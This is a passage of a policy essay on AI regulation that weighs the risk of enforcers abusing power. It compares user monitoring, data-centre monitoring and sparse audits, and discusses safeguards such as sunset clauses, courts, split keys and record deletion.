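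Plan A is supposed to prevent this by spreading AI more widely. It would raise the limit on capability slowly and require research to be published, which would let other developers catch up. Smaller powers would receive a share of the chips when they joined. The planners predict that by 2035 about ten companies in three to six countries would each have at least a quarter as much computing power as the leader. The public would also have about a decade to watch superintelligence develop and to demand new protections. These are forecasts by people who favour the plan, but they describe a less concentrated industry than one in which a single company wins.

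States already supervise important industries without becoming tyrannies. Alexander recalls a story about a Washington insider who grew tired of technologists saying that only a world dictatorship could enforce a rule, when the government had regulated something like eggs or milk the same way for fifty years. Banks report suspicious payments, yet most people in democracies do not feel they live under a dictatorship.

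Even so, governments sometimes use control over banking against protesters. In February 2022 Canada used emergency powers to have banks freeze more than 200 accounts linked to truck drivers' protests, without a court order. The government gave up the powers after nine days, and a federal court ruled in 2024 that their use was unjustified. The case shows how quickly a government can turn a financial system against its opponents, but also that a country with working courts and elections can recover.

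Another contributor to the 2023 debate about a pause pointed out that regulation has held back whole technologies without a police state. American rules made nuclear power so expensive that companies almost stopped building new plants for decades, while the rest of the economy grew. Fear and bureaucracy also restrained human cloning and experiments on altering the climate. But the writer thought that preventing an invention is much easier than stopping people from copying one. Firms that delegate decisions use AI that already exists, so these examples support a pause in development better than a limit on delegation.

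Suppose an unregulated AI race has a 10% chance of ending with a small group in permanent control, and a limit on AI would cut this to 5%. If that risk were all that mattered, the limit would be worth having only if its enforcers added less than 5 percentage points of the same risk. Nobody knows the real numbers, but how much risk the enforcers add depends heavily on how legislators design the system.

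### When governments keep the powers and drop the protections

A commenter on *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argued against relying on a plan's safeguards. For any plan that controls AI without concentrating power, a nearly identical plan would give more power to whoever carries it out, and the governments and companies in charge would benefit more from choosing that one. China, for example, would have no obvious reason to insist on privacy for chatbot users when it could agree to the rest of Plan A without it.

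Alexander concedes that a less idealistic government could adopt Plan A's ban on new open-weight models, which concentrates power, without its duty to publish research, which spreads it. The critic who wrote the essay also doubts that other democracies would have much influence, because China would object to any arrangement that let them outvote it.

The commenter's argument is strong, but it goes too far if it means that safeguards never last. Governments have accepted independent courts and free elections even though rulers would often prefer to be without them, usually because other people had enough power to insist. The commenter allows that a well-informed public might force politicians to keep the protections, but is very pessimistic about the chances. A safeguard is therefore more likely to last if removing it would hurt someone who can fight back, or if the system cannot work without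 it. In Plan A, a government can end zero data retention without disturbing the monitoring of chips. If the monitoring equipment could not read messages, a government would have to replace it to read them, and other countries might notice.

### Five questions for any proposed system

A legislator judging a proposal can ask what it would give its operators and what would happen if they became hostile. The table compares three systems. The first monitors conversations with AI, the second monitors data centres using only chip counts, power meters and hashes, and the third audits a small number of firms.

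| Question | Monitoring users | Monitoring data centres | Sparse audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees what? | The state or its AI can read everyone's conversations | Inspectors see how many chips a site has and whether they are training a model | Auditors see the files of the firms they visit |
| Who can stop whom? | The state can cut off any person or group | The state can halt a whole site, including its lawful users | The inspectorate can fine a firm, which can appeal |
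| Who is exempt? | Probably the security services and the system's own AI | Probably secret military sites, unless a treaty covers them | Households, and perhaps public agencies |
| Who can end it? | The legislature, whose members the system also monitors | The legislature or, under a treaty, the governments that signed it | The legislature, by cutting the budget |
| What would the worst plausible government inherit? | A record of its opponents' plans | A map of the country's AI and a way to switch it off | Old case files and a way to harass chosen firms |

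The last question deserves the most weight, because a system may remain in use under several governments. If, for illustration, there is a 2% chance each year that a government willing to abuse the system comes to power, the chance of this happening at least once is 18% over ten years and 45% over thirty.

Before the Second World War, Dutch officials kept a detailed population register that included people's religion. The officials who designed it had not planned for an occupier to control it, but after Germany invaded in 1940, the occupiers used it to help find Jews for deportation. In March 1943, resistance members set fire to the registry in Amsterdam, but most of the cards survived.

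Monitoring users does worst on almost every question. A hostile government could use it against strikers without new equipment or staff. The government's opponents would probably also censor themselves once they knew the state could read what they typed.

Monitoring data centres is much safer as long as inspectors cannot read messages. A government that wanted to spy on users would have to install taps or order companies to hand over their records, which would take time and might become public. The power to halt a site is harder to make safe, since a government could use it during an election to shut down AI services its opponents relied on. Requiring a court order, as suggested earlier for cutting off a model, would help, especially if a second body also had to agree.

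Sparse audits leave the fewest records and inspectors for a hostile government to misuse. If the inspectorate chose 2% of firms by lottery each year, it would have visited about 18% of them after ten years, and it could have deleted most of the files by then. A hostile government that wanted to watch everyone would have to hire thousands of inspectors, any of whom might refuse or talk to a journalist. Its easiest abuse would be to send auditors repeatedly to an unfriendly newspaper, but a public lottery would expose this.

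The safest system also catches the fewest violators. Reports from software suppliers and rewards for informants inside firms would help it catch more without giving the state access to everyone's conversations. Exempting any public agency would leave a serious gap, so an independent auditor should inspect ministries and the inspectorate under the same rules as everyone else, though someone would then have to supervise the auditor.

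### Keeping the enforcer under control

A law with a sunset clause expires on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. The Patriot Act had one for the section that let the government demand business records, but not for the section that let it delay notice of a search. The records section was due to expire at the end of 2005, but Congress renewed it several times, and it lapsed in March 2020, more than eighteen years after the September 11 attacks. In the meantime, the NSA used it to collect records of most Americans' phone calls.

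Sunset clauses work slowly, and they do not help if a hostile government has the votes to renew the law. An AI inspectorate's powers would be easier to end if renewal needed a two-thirds majority, because the governing party would then usually need some of its opponents' votes. The inspectorate should also have to publish evidence of its results before each vote. When its powers expired, it would have to delete its records and remove its equipment, or a later government could restart the system within days.

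A special court repeatedly approved the NSA's phone records programme from 2006, but it met in secret and normally heard only the government's side. In February 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a different surveillance law because the people who brought it could not prove that the government had monitored them. Edward Snowden revealed the phone programme that June, and in 2015 an ordinary appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorised it.

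The judges could protect people only after someone told them what was happening. The law should therefore require the inspectorate to notify everyone whose records it reads, within a fixed time, so that they can sue. Even a secret court is better than none. In 2022, for example, the same special court described how an FBI employee had searched an intelligence database for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The public learned of the search a year later.

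Bostrom suggests designing surveillance systems to operate only when several independent bodies give permission, and to show each official only the information they need. Encryption could enforce the permission requirement by dividing the key to the records among the bodies. He sees no fundamental technical barrier, but does not estimate how likely governments are to build such a system well.

Dividing the keys achieves little if the president appoints the heads of all the bodies that hold them, so the hard part is making those bodies independent. One key could go to a court, another to a committee led by the opposition and a third to a body outside the government's control. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposes that a citizens' assembly set the pace of AI development. The assembly would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both AI companies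 and national governments. A similar assembly could decide whether an inspectorate kept its powers. Members chosen by lot would have no careers in the inspectorate to protect, but they would still depend on experts to explain the system and on a government willing to obey their decision.

A public audit with access to secret files can influence a legislature. In 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent American agency, examined the National Security Agency's phone records programme. It found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States, and Congress ended the bulk collection the next year. But in January 2025 the Trump administration removed three of the board's members, leaving too few to open new investigations. An auditor of the AI inspectorate would need a fixed term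 and a guaranteed budget, and only the legislature should be able to dismiss it.

Deleting records early gives stronger protection than auditing their use, because a later government can dismiss an auditor but cannot search files that no longer exist. But the inspectorate would lose some evidence about repeat offenders, and a firm might need its file for an appeal. A reasonable rule would be to delete the records of cleared firms within weeks, and those of violators once their appeals and any probation had ended.
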